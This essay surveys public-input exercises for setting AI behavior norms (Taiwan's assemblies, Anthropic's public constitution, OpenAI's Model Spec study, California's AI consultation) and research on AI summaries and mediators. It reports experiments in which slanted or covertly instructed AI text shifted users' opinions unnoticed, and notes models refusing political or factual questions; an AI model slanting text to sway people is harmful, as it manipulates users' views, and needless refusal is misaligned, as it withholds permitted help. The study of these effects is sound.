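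In March 2024 the government held an assembly on deepfake advertisements, which scammers were using to defraud people online. It texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask, as Tang recalls, how people felt about the problem and what Taiwan should do about it. Thousands volunteered, and the organizers chose 447 who matched the population in characteristics such as gender, occupation and place of residence. They met online in groups of ten. Tang says that AI only facilitated, and that participants had to convince the other nine in their group before an idea could go further. An official's account on archive.tw (2024) dates the assembly to March 23 and mentions a meeting with major AI companies about reliability and responsibility.

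This design has more in common with a deliberative poll than with Polis, because people heard each other's reasons and the organizers controlled who took part. Tang says the selection also kept "Beijing trolls" out of the discussion. An open Polis page offers less protection because it identifies people mainly by a browser cookie, so one person who clears the cookie can count as several.

The text message still framed the problem. It described deepfakes as a challenge to information integrity, and "What should we do about it?" assumes that somebody should act. A person who worried more about censorship than about scams could say so, but would first have to dispute that assumption. The requirement to convince nine other people probably also favored moderate proposals, as group-informed consensus does on Polis.

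vTaiwan returned to Polis for a consultation on AI regulation in December 2024, which *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes. Online, 104 people voted, and the software found five opinion groups, or about 21 people per group on average. Three days after the online count, 44 people attended a workshop in Taipei, where they discussed statements that had divided opinion and then voted on the same statements again.

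Repeating the vote after a discussion adds the reasons that Polis leaves out, and keeping the wording the same means that rewording cannot explain any change in the votes. But the participants were self-selected, and no control group voted twice without a discussion. The researchers' consensus index, the share of responses that match the majority opinion, also does not show which side the majority is on. If a group went from 60% in favor of a rule to 70% against it, the index would rise from 0.6 to 0.7.

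Interest in such assemblies has spread as demand for AI rules has grown. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026), an interview published in October, Tang comments on communities' growing interest in alternative ways to bring about change. In his introduction, Kevin Frazier argues that polls indicate only broadly how people may judge different proposals. Taiwan's text message shows an advantage of assemblies over polls, since it let people suggest proposals that no pollster had listed. Their answers could still depend on how the organizers described the problem.

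### Testing frames on Polis

Few Polis organizers have randomized any part of a conversation, so records of past conversations show how people voted on one set of statements but not how they would have voted on another. If participants in one conversation favor strict rules for chatbots and participants in another do not, the difference could come from the seed statements, the moderators or the participants themselves. Comparing more conversations does not solve this, because organizers who expect a hostile public may write different seed statements from those who expect a friendly one.

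At least one randomized trial has tested how to present the results. Gelauff describes the 2024 experiment, in which Venkat showed a nationally representative sample summaries produced by different algorithms. People felt better represented by a summary from a method based on social choice, the mathematical study of voting, than by the one from Polis. The trial compared ways of choosing statements for a summary and did not test whether seed statements change votes.

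Between March 2025 and July 2026, a programming error caused Polis to stop favoring popular statements and give all statements roughly the same chance of appearing. Gelauff suggests that comparing conversations from this period with others could show how much Polis's usual way of ordering statements affects agreement. The comparison would be stronger than most evidence from Polis because no organizer chose the change to suit a topic. It would still need enough similar conversations from inside and outside this period, and researchers would have to find out which version of the software each one used.

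A developer could get a clearer answer by running two Polis conversations at once, with the same prompt and moderation rules, and randomly assigning each person to one of them. One might open with seed statements about loneliness and adults' freedom, the other with seed statements about dependence and company profits. Both would include the same ten test statements on what romantic chatbots may do, and the developer would compare how the two groups voted on them. The developer could also read the statements participants wrote themselves, to see whether people who started with the seeds about dependence ever brought up freedom.

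## Public input without prepared arguments: Anthropic, OpenAI and California

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project held a vote on Polis and trained a language model on the statements that did best. OpenAI later asked people to rank chatbot responses, and California asked its residents to write about AI in their own words. None of these exercises gave people prepared arguments for and against a norm, but the organizers still chose what people reacted to. Anthropic's participants read sample statements, OpenAI's ranked ready-made responses, and California's answered three questions that were mostly about work.

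### A constitution by public vote

For the Anthropic experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced unusable answers. In the instructions, they told participants that their contributions would become rules for training a chatbot.

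The researchers entered 21 seed statements after a pilot without any, in which participants were confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise. The seeds covered a range of views, from "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" to a statement that it should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful. Seven drew directly on the constitution Anthropic was already using for its Claude models.

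Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably made little difference, since participants could eventually vote on 275 statements and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see the seeds. However, participants had to cast 30 votes, or vote on everything available, before they could write anything, so the first people to write had already read all 21 seeds. Later participants read what those people wrote, so the seeds could have influenced people who never saw them.

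Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept about a quarter of the statements after moderation. They removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and unclear statements, and rewrote some others so they could be included. They also removed ideas they thought a change to the constitution couldn't implement, such as "The AI should report illegal activity." That was a reasonable technical judgment about a 2023 chatbot, but it kept participants from voting on a real question about AI behavior. An AI agent with access to email could report a crime, and people may well disagree about whether it should.

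### From votes to training rules

Polis found two opinion groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by group-informed consensus. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took statements from the top of the list until the public version had 95 as well. They wanted the two documents to be similar in length and density so that their unmodified training would be likely to work. The resulting cutoff was a score of 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees with it. The cutoff would have been higher if Anthropic's constitution had contained fewer ideas.

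Three researchers merged similar statements, and the team reworded the results as instructions for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The researchers tried to change as little as possible, but this edit turns a minimum standard into something to maximize. A person could want a respectful chatbot without wanting the most respectful possible answer, especially if a blunter one would be more useful.

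About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. Some of this overlap may come from the seven seeds based on the company's text, so it doesn't reliably measure how far the public and the company agreed independently. The public version put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities than Anthropic's did, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

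The researchers also measured how divided people were about each statement:

polarization = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

The median polarization across all statements was 0.25, which is the score a statement gets if, for example, 80% agree, 5% disagree and the rest pass. Huang and colleagues conclude that participants tended to agree on how chatbots should behave. But a participant could vote for free speech and against offensive language without having to say which matters more when a user asks for an offensive joke.

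### How the public's model behaved

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The company's constitution produced a slightly higher harmlessness score, but the difference was only just statistically significant. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including age, religion and disability.

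When the researchers compared the models' answers to survey questions about political opinions with those of Americans, the public's model resembled every political group slightly less than the company's model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to more frequent refusals to give an opinion, probably because of the principles about impartiality. People had asked for an unbiased chatbot, but they had not been asked whether they would accept one that was less willing to answer political questions.

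The pattern reversed on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the company's model declined to answer. The researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences between the models, so the examples show how the answers could differ but are a poor guide to how often they did.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic trained a research model to compare it with one trained on the constitution the company was using then. The experiment is not evidence that the public helped write the constitution for Anthropic's current models.

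### OpenAI's four responses

The collective alignment study that OpenAI published in August 2025 showed people sample conversations instead of abstract statements, so they didn't have to imagine what a rule would mean in a conversation. Roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts from imaginary users, ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained the ranking.

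Participants did not read the Model Spec. To find out whether they agreed with it, OpenAI gave the Spec and the same four responses to a reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, which ranked the responses by how well they followed the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

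The 80% figure depends on the ranker as well as on the Spec. OpenAI points out that the Spec leaves room for interpretation, and that the ranker's earlier training had included data on human preferences. The ranker might therefore agree with people partly because it had already learned what people like. Running it without the Spec would help to separate the effect of the Spec from that of the earlier training. If it still agreed with people nearly 80% of the time, the figure would be weak evidence about whether the public supports OpenAI's rules.

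OpenAI also chose which situations people judged. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoVal*, a later account of the same data, that the prompts came from parts of the Spec that could plausibly be considered subjective, such as empathy, erotica and political manipulation. One imaginary user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Another, a manager, thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. Choosing difficult cases makes the study more useful but probably lowers agreement. It also means that people could not object to rules that OpenAI regarded as settled.

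The choice of responses matters as much as the choice of prompts, because people can only rank the responses they are given. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to be her boyfriend, and the four responses are a curt refusal, a warm refusal, a suggestion to meet people and a list of dating tips. Most people might rank the warm refusal first. A developer could then report that the public wants chatbots to decline romance kindly, even though none of the responses said yes.

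OpenAI tried to prevent this by generating responses that represented different opinions, but its two descriptions of the method don't quite match. According to the August report, three responses covered a range of realistic views and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Hitzig and colleagues write that a model generated responses from varying viewpoints and the team picked four at random. A random draw could leave out a viewpoint that many participants held.

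### Which wishes changed the Model Spec

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings, suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read people's judgments and wrote proposals, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as how people wanted a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

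OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It divided them into clarifications, where people wanted what OpenAI already intended but the Spec's wording was unclear, and changes of principle. It adopted some, postponed others and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. The company had warned that it was less likely to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy, which users cannot override, so public input had the most influence over defaults and wording.

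OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each behavior in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. Its reviewers did weigh them, considering, for instance, whether permissive rules could enable mass manipulation and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. Someone who ranks four answers to one user's political request has little reason to think about the effects of a million such requests. OpenAI also did not show participants the final proposals, so they could not correct any misunderstandings of their views.

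### The criteria in CoVal

The data that Hitzig and colleagues released in January 2026 include participants' reasons as well as their rankings. After ranking the responses to a prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could also write their own. The cleaned dataset contains 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

The six criteria were the closest thing in the study to a prepared list of considerations. Hitzig and colleagues warn that they may have anchored people's answers or missed concerns specific to a prompt. People saw the criteria only after ranking that prompt's responses, so the criteria couldn't affect that ranking, but they could still influence how people thought about the next prompt. Participants also didn't see what others had written, so one person's unusual but persuasive reason couldn't change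 anyone else's mind.

The scoring also favored the ready-made criteria. In the full version of the dataset, a response earns credit for each criterion it meets:

credit = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

Suppose 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average rating of 8. Its score is 8 × 2 = 16. A criterion that one participant wrote and also rated 8 scores 8 × 1 = 8, because only its author could rate it. There is good reason to trust a rating from 16 people more than a rating from one, but the participant's criterion scored lower partly because OpenAI never showed it to the other 15.

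A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, selected and merged with the help of a language model. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to cover only those advantages, without moral commentary, while others wanted it to discuss the effects on women. The short version includes an instruction to mention gender equality and drops the instruction to stick to the question. Most participants may have preferred this, but a reader of the short version would not know that participants disagreed.

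Even the remaining criteria sometimes seem to conflict. For a chatbot advising a parent who wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, they include avoiding personal opinions and affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people see that affirmation as basic respect, but some religious parents would consider it a personal opinion.

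To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank fresh responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses had different scores, the typical participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the participants' combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. The criteria are therefore better at predicting a group's average preference than any one person's.

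In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that around 1,000 people had reviewed model behavior and proposed rules in earlier pilots. Its more recent *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the kinds of public feedback the company is still investing in.

### California's questions about work

California used the most open format of the three. On May 7, 2026, the state opened a questionnaire to all residents through Engaged California, a public consultation program first used for recovery from the Los Angeles fires. According to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*, the state asked how AI had affected people's jobs and workplaces, how they expected it to affect the economy, and what the government should do about these effects.

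People could write whatever they liked, but the questions suggested where to start. The last question assumes that the government should do something, as Taiwan's text message about deepfakes did. The introduction in Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026) told readers that the changes AI brings to work come with "a host of concerns" and that their views would inform policy that "puts people first." After reading this, a shop owner who had saved money with AI might have felt less invited to reply than a translator who had lost clients.

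On May 21, before the questionnaire closed on July 2, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to use the findings "to the extent practicable." The California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you* quotes the executive order.

In the second phase, small groups discussed the ideas submitted. In *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026), the California Governor's Office promised that the groups would reflect the state's workforce and said the goal was to find areas of agreement. The Office of Data and Innovation chose participants by lottery from people who had answered the questionnaire and volunteered to talk. A lottery keeps organizers from picking their favorites, but it cannot bring in people who never signed up. In Engaged California's *What we heard*, the state reports that over 2,700 people participated in total,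 about one in every 14,000 residents, all self-selected as in any open comment process.

### From comments to themes

Government Technology reported that the state planned to let staff ask a language model what people were writing about while comments were still arriving, and to use the model to help sort the comments for the final report. A dashboard also showed which regions and industries few comments had come from, so that staff could seek more from them.

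The state has described its method in more detail for an earlier consultation, in which 1,469 state employees left 2,477 comments on making government more efficient. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* explains that staff first hoped to rank the most popular solutions but gave up because the comments were too long and varied to match. Researchers then sorted a random sample by hand to create categories, and a language model applied these to the rest. Staff compared the model's labels with their own and corrected its instructions. The model sometimes assigned all 65 subthemes to a comment it could not place.

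Switching from solutions to themes was a fair way to handle messy data, but it changes what the results mean. "Tax companies that replace workers with AI" and "Don't tax companies for using AI" could both go under a theme such as "taxes and AI." A theme's size shows how many people raised a subject, but not how many want a particular policy.

### What the October report found

Newsom released the AI consultation report on October 13, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), three themes had the strongest support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. Individual participants asked for openness about data centers, for bias tests before a model's release, and for companies to "open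 up their black box."

None of these themes is specifically about jobs, though the questionnaire was. People may have used the open comments to answer the question they thought the state should have asked. If so, this is a strength of the format, because a survey with fixed answers about employment would have missed these concerns. The group discussions may also have widened the subject, or staff may have chosen themes broad enough to cover many different comments.

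The state's own summary also made the question sound broader than it was. Engaged California's results page says participants shared how they think AI should be "built, used, and governed." Someone who read only that description would probably not guess that the state had asked about work and the economy, and could misinterpret the absence of comments on other topics. For example, Newsom's wider AI policy includes a law on companion chatbots used by children, but a lack of comments about such chatbots would not mean that Californians were unconcerned about them.

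### What opposing reasons might change

None of the three exercises included a comparison group that read opposing reasons, so the last column of this table is inference.

| Exercise | What people responded to | What the format left out | Conclusion that might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Short statements about "the AI" | What a principle costs when it conflicts with another | People largely agree on how chatbots should behave |
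| OpenAI, 2025 | Four responses to one user's request | Effects across many users, and other participants' reasons | Where people differ from the Model Spec on political and sexual content |
| California, 2026 | Three questions about work, the economy and government | Specific policies with their costs, at least in the questionnaire | Support for particular rules, such as bias tests before release |

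The agreement in Anthropic's vote looks the most fragile. Impartiality was popular, but its supporters might have divided if they had read that an impartial chatbot may refuse to discuss politics with them. Some would have accepted the refusals for the sake of fairness. The principles on access for people with disabilities would probably have kept more of their support, since it is harder to think of a user who loses much from a clear and accessible answer.

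California's broad themes may also be fairly robust. In YouGov's test, the case against a pause on AI development barely lowered support for one, and Americans who read good news about AI still favored stricter rules on average. Support for individual policies can shift more. Oregon's Measure 73 lost much of its support once voters read a detailed critique. Support for a requirement to test every model for bias might also fall if people learned that it would delay useful products or burden small companies, or rise if they learned how a biased hiring tool had treated applicants.

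Whether arguments would have made OpenAI's participants favor more or less caution probably depends on which arguments they heard. Participants who thought about children or mass political persuasion might have ranked cautious responses higher, while those who thought about adults' freedom or a company's power over political speech might have ranked them lower. OpenAI's reviewers considered the risks of permissive rules after the participants had finished. If OpenAI had presented participants with both those risks and the case for adults' freedom, it could have learned whether they agreed with its reasons for refusing some of what they wanted.

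## AI-written summaries and group statements

California planned to use a language model to help sort residents' comments, and OpenAI used one to merge people's criteria for good answers. The executives and officials who act on such consultations may read only the condensed version. A language model might misrepresent what people said, and a slanted summary might change what its readers endorse. Researchers have mostly tested these two risks separately, and either can occur without the other. If a developer's staff set a norm after reading a summary that left out a minority's views, the omission could affect the norm even if the summary persuaded nobody. If participants read that summary before voting, it could also change their votes, even if every sentence in it is true.

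### How well summaries represent comments

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a large test of whether summaries reflect what people wrote. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, in a dataset called DeliberationBank. Five questions asked whether people supported or opposed something, such as tariffs or government health insurance. The other five were open-ended, including "How has AI changed your life?"

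Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary. They scored it from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it.

Rating every further summary this way would take thousands more people, so the researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict the ratings. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, it scores the summary on each quality from 0 to 1. They used it to score summaries by 18 language models, each condensing between 10 and 300 opinions at a time.

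Average scores ranged from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5-Mini. The judge was trained on ratings converted from *r* to (*r* + 1) ÷ 8, so these scores correspond to about 3.4 and 4.0 on the raters' five-point scale. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, then leveled off.

All the models represented minority views less well. The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about AI in people's lives, and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. The opinions of those who said yes scored up to 0.08 lower on representativeness for tariffs, or about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and about 0.02 lower for AI.

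The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. Across all ten questions, these scored 0.036 lower than the rest, while randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001. The two methods identified mostly different people. One person had an unusual story about using AI to help ferment kombucha but did not feel in the minority. Another felt alone in wanting more data before judging tariffs, which was a fairly common view.

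Suppose that, of 100 people who comment on romantic chatbots, 85 want chatbots to decline romance and 15 want adults to be free to choose it. The summary "Commenters want chatbots to decline romance" leaves out the 15, while "Commenters were divided" makes the split seem much more even than it was. "Most wanted chatbots to decline romance, though some disagreed" is accurate but omits the reasons for disagreeing, which may be what the developer most needs to know.

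An average score can hide such a problem. If the summary scores 0.62 with each of the 85 and 0.54 with each of the 15, its average is

0.85 × 0.62 + 0.15 × 0.54 ≈ 0.61.

A developer choosing between models by their average scores would barely notice how the dissenters fared.

Some gap is likely even with a fair summary, because if the 15 dissenters get about 15% of the text, each will find less of their own view in it than a member of the majority does. The scores do not separate this effect from a real omission. The researchers also asked the models for "an overall summary" without telling them to include minority views, so a more careful prompt might narrow the gap. Newer models may do better too, although the average gap barely varied among the 18 tested (from 0.031 to 0.040), which suggests that greater ability alone may not close it.

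The judge's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose language model in the same test. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, the judge's correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. It may also give unusual opinions lower scores because few of them appeared in its training data. A developer asking about romantic chatbots would therefore need new human ratings and could not rely on the judge alone to score its summaries.

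The study's appendix reports no consistent effect of comment order, although its introduction lists order bias among the findings. When GPT-5-Mini and a Qwen model summarized 500 or 1,000 opinions, those near the start of the list fared about as well as those near the end.

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), a newer evaluation using news articles, reports that summarizing tools removed political slant more often than they added it on every topic. However, articles favorable to Republicans received neutral summaries more often than articles critical of them. Neutral wording suits news better than consultations. If the 15 dissenters are furious about a company's paternalism, a summary saying they "raised concerns" is more neutral than their comments but tells the developer less about how strongly they feel.

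A language model can also change comments before anyone summarizes them. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues (2026) found that models used to edit social media posts systematically altered the direction of people's messages on contested topics. If many commenters used the same writing tool, even an accurate summary of their comments would reproduce the tool's slant.

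### Government consultations and Polis

Governments already use language models to summarize public comments. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) announces a study with the OECD of 50 uses of AI in public participation across 22 countries. Finding patterns in comments and summarizing them is one of the most common uses. In Cambridge, England, an AI tool roughly halved the time staff needed to analyze written responses to a 2024 consultation.

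Time savings don't show whether a summary is accurate, because staff who finish in half the time could still miss an objection that they would have noticed by reading everything. California's staff learned more about accuracy by comparing the model's labels for state employees' comments with their own labels. A summary sentence such as "Many respondents worried about privacy" is harder to check than a label, because staff have to look through the whole collection instead of a single comment.

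A fair test of such a tool would also measure how often people disagree with each other. Two analysts could label the same comments independently, and the organizer could check whether the model differs from each analyst more than the analysts differ from each other. Without this comparison, the organizer couldn't judge an agreement rate of 80% between the model and staff, which could be excellent if the categories are vague but poor if they are simple.

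Language models could also help Polis process the meaning of what participants write. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) notes that Polis and similar tools have a limited capacity to do this. A language model could read the statements each opinion group supports and describe the group in a paragraph. This would help in large conversations, such as a Finnish one in 2024 with over 18,000 participants.

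Readers could check part of such a paragraph against the votes. If the model wrote that one group opposes romantic chatbots, anyone could look up how the group voted. But if it added that the group "wants to protect vulnerable people," that would be a guess, because Polis does not record why people vote as they do. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, support using AI to condense large discussions, but warn that minority views are often underrepresented both in the text that models learn from and in the summaries they write.

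### Whether slanted text changes opinions

Early evidence suggests that slanted AI text can change the opinions of people who write with it. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. In a survey afterward, 45% of people whose assistant favored social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the opposite direction.

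Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who disagreed, 30% thought so, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that suggestions favoring standardized tests in education moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. The effect was weaker for other participants, who read the same arguments as a list before writing. The list is closer to what a participant in a consultation would see, so the writing experiments probably overstate the influence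 of a summary that people only read.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions weeks beforehand on topics including the death penalty and genetically modified organisms. Opinions again moved toward the assistant's side, while the control group's did not shift. Most participants again thought the suggestions were balanced.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested summaries that people only read. They showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Some participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

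The summary contained only information already on the page, yet it moved attitudes by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. Summaries about harms also moved support for related policies by 0.34 points, while summaries about benefits had no clear effect on policy support. The difference between these two effects was too small to be statistically reliable, so we can't yet conclude that only summaries about harms can change policy views.

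This is the closest parallel to a slanted summary of public comments, because selection and emphasis alone produced the shift. Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who said they knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI. Many people know little about how chatbots should behave, so they could be similarly easy to influence.

A model can slant a summary without being instructed to. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia summaries, and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o. Those who read the model's default version gave slightly more liberal answers on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, than those who read Wikipedia.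 A deliberately liberal version had about twice the effect. A conservative version moved opinions the other way, mainly among conservatives.

A difference in tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding that AI summaries make news more neutral. The news tools condensed existing articles, while GPT-4o selected what to include about an event. Summarizing public comments involves some of both, since the model has a source text but has to select which of thousands of remarks to mention.

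The table shows how far opinions moved toward each text's side, as a percentage of the answer scale's full length. The topics and comparison groups differed, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Slanted text | Shift in opinion | Shift in policy support |
|---|---|---|
| Search summary of benefits only | 7.5 | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Search summary of harms only | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o's default history, compared with Wikipedia | 2.5 | not separated |
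| GPT-4o's liberal history, compared with Wikipedia | 5.3 | not separated |
| GPT-4o's conservative history, compared with Wikipedia | 2.8 | not separated |
| Writing assistant that favors standardized tests | about 12 | not separated |

Shifts of this size would rarely overturn a large majority, but they could decide a close result. For example, after Meta's 2023 forum, Americans opposed letting informed users have romantic chatbots by only six percentage points. However, none of these experiments concerned an AI behavior norm, and all measured opinions soon after people read or wrote the text.

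The form of a summary of a discussion can also affect readers' opinions. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed 144 people simulated online threads with different kinds of AI summary. When a summary gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, people moved further toward the majority than when they read only the comments. Prose summaries made polarized threads seem more balanced than they were, and people changed their opinions less.

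The organizer with 100 comments could describe them most exactly by writing "85% want chatbots to decline romance," but that figure may pull later participants toward the majority. A paragraph about what "some" and "others" want avoids this pull, though it may make the 15 people in the minority look like 50. The organizer could show participants the reasons on each side while they form their opinions, and publish the percentages after the vote.

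Summaries can also affect what people write next. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media. AI summaries improved the quality of comments, but people engaged less with the threads and wrote comments that resembled the summary more closely. If an organizer posts a summary halfway through a consultation, later comments may repeat its themes, and the final report could present that repetition as evidence that the themes were popular all along.

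### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

A summary describes what people already think, including their disagreements. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Google DeepMind researchers describe the Habermas Machine, a system they built to look for a statement that a group's members can endorse together. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding.

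The process begins with a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" Each member of a small group writes a short opinion with reasons. A language model reads all the opinions and writes a set of candidate statements, for example 32, that combine them in different ways. A second model, the reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates. The system then combines the predicted rankings like votes in an election.

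In the experiments, participants themselves ranked several of the resulting statements and wrote critiques of the winner. The system used the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to produce revised versions, which participants then ranked. Finally, they chose between the initial winner and the top-ranked revision. Each question took about 15 minutes.

Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to producing statements that groups endorsed. One way to count the predicted votes is the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs and elects any candidate that beats all the others. Suppose five people discuss romantic chatbots and the model writes three candidates:

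- A: Chatbots should decline romance.
- B: Adults should be able to switch romance on, with regular reminders that they are talking to a machine.
- C: Adults should have romantic chatbots without restrictions.

If three of five people rank A first, B second and C last, and the other two rank them in reverse, A beats both B and C by three votes to two, even though two people like A least. If one of the three comes to prefer B to A, B beats both A and C by three votes to two.

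A different counting rule could select another norm from the same opinions. The researchers' earlier system tested rules that ranged from weighing everyone's preferences equally to considering only the most dissatisfied person. The latter would pick B in both cases, because B is nobody's last choice. A developer that uses such a system therefore decides in advance how much protection a minority gets. Tessler and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since outsiders can inspect a counting rule more easily than the inner workings of a language model.

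### What happened to opinions and minorities

The experiments involved 5,734 participants. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), which reviews the results, a little over 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, a modest lead given that 50% would mean no preference. Participants also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The system wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes, so it might be useful even if people liked both equally.

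Participants approved of the statements more after the round of critiques. Tessler and colleagues report that this held after accounting for the extra time and effort participants had spent, which makes it less likely that they approved of the statements more simply because they had worked on them.

Groups were also less divided after the process than before. Tessler (2024) presents agreement in groups of five on a scale that amounts to

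agreement = |number in favor − number against| ÷ 5.

A group split three to two scores 20%, and a group split four to one scores 60%. A higher score shows that members moved closer together, but not which side they moved toward or why.

The researchers repeated the study with a demographically representative sample in the United Kingdom, and on certain topics separate groups shifted in the same direction. The better arguments may have persuaded people in each group. But all the groups used the same AI mediator, so a slight bias in its statements could have steered them all the same way. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give some groups a mediator built on a different language model and see whether those groups still shifted in the same direction.

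Minority views were better represented here than in ordinary summaries. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and the statements revised after the critiques gave minority views more than their share. This may be desirable in a statement that everyone is supposed to accept, but it would mislead a developer who took the statement as a measure of how many people hold each view.

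The system can weigh only the opinions it receives, which becomes a problem when an organizer divides many people into small groups. Suppose the organizer randomly splits the 100 commenters on romantic chatbots into 20 groups of five. The chance that a given group contains none of the 15 dissenters is

(85 × 84 × 83 × 82 × 81) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.44.

About nine of the 20 groups would therefore write a statement without hearing from any dissenter, even if the system treated everyone in each group fairly.

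### Objections to machine-made consensus

Critics of the Habermas Machine have mostly questioned its purpose rather than its statistical results. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, accepts the findings as statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) credits the critique round with pushing people beyond their initial reactions, but notes that participants never interact directly. They cannot ask a dissenter what happened to make them feel that way, as people in a deliberative poll can.

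*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes two further objections. Volpe argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, so a system that searches for the most acceptable statement may work against the free exchange Habermas had in mind. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of what to optimize, the training data and the counting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. The example of the five people supports the point about the counting rule, because the same opinions can produce a ban or a compromise depending on which rule is used.

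Volpe's objection matters most when a real choice still has to be made, because a group can endorse a vague statement without settling the main dispute, as happened with Uber in Taiwan. The defense is that agreement on part of a problem is still useful, and that participants who find a statement empty can say so in their critiques.

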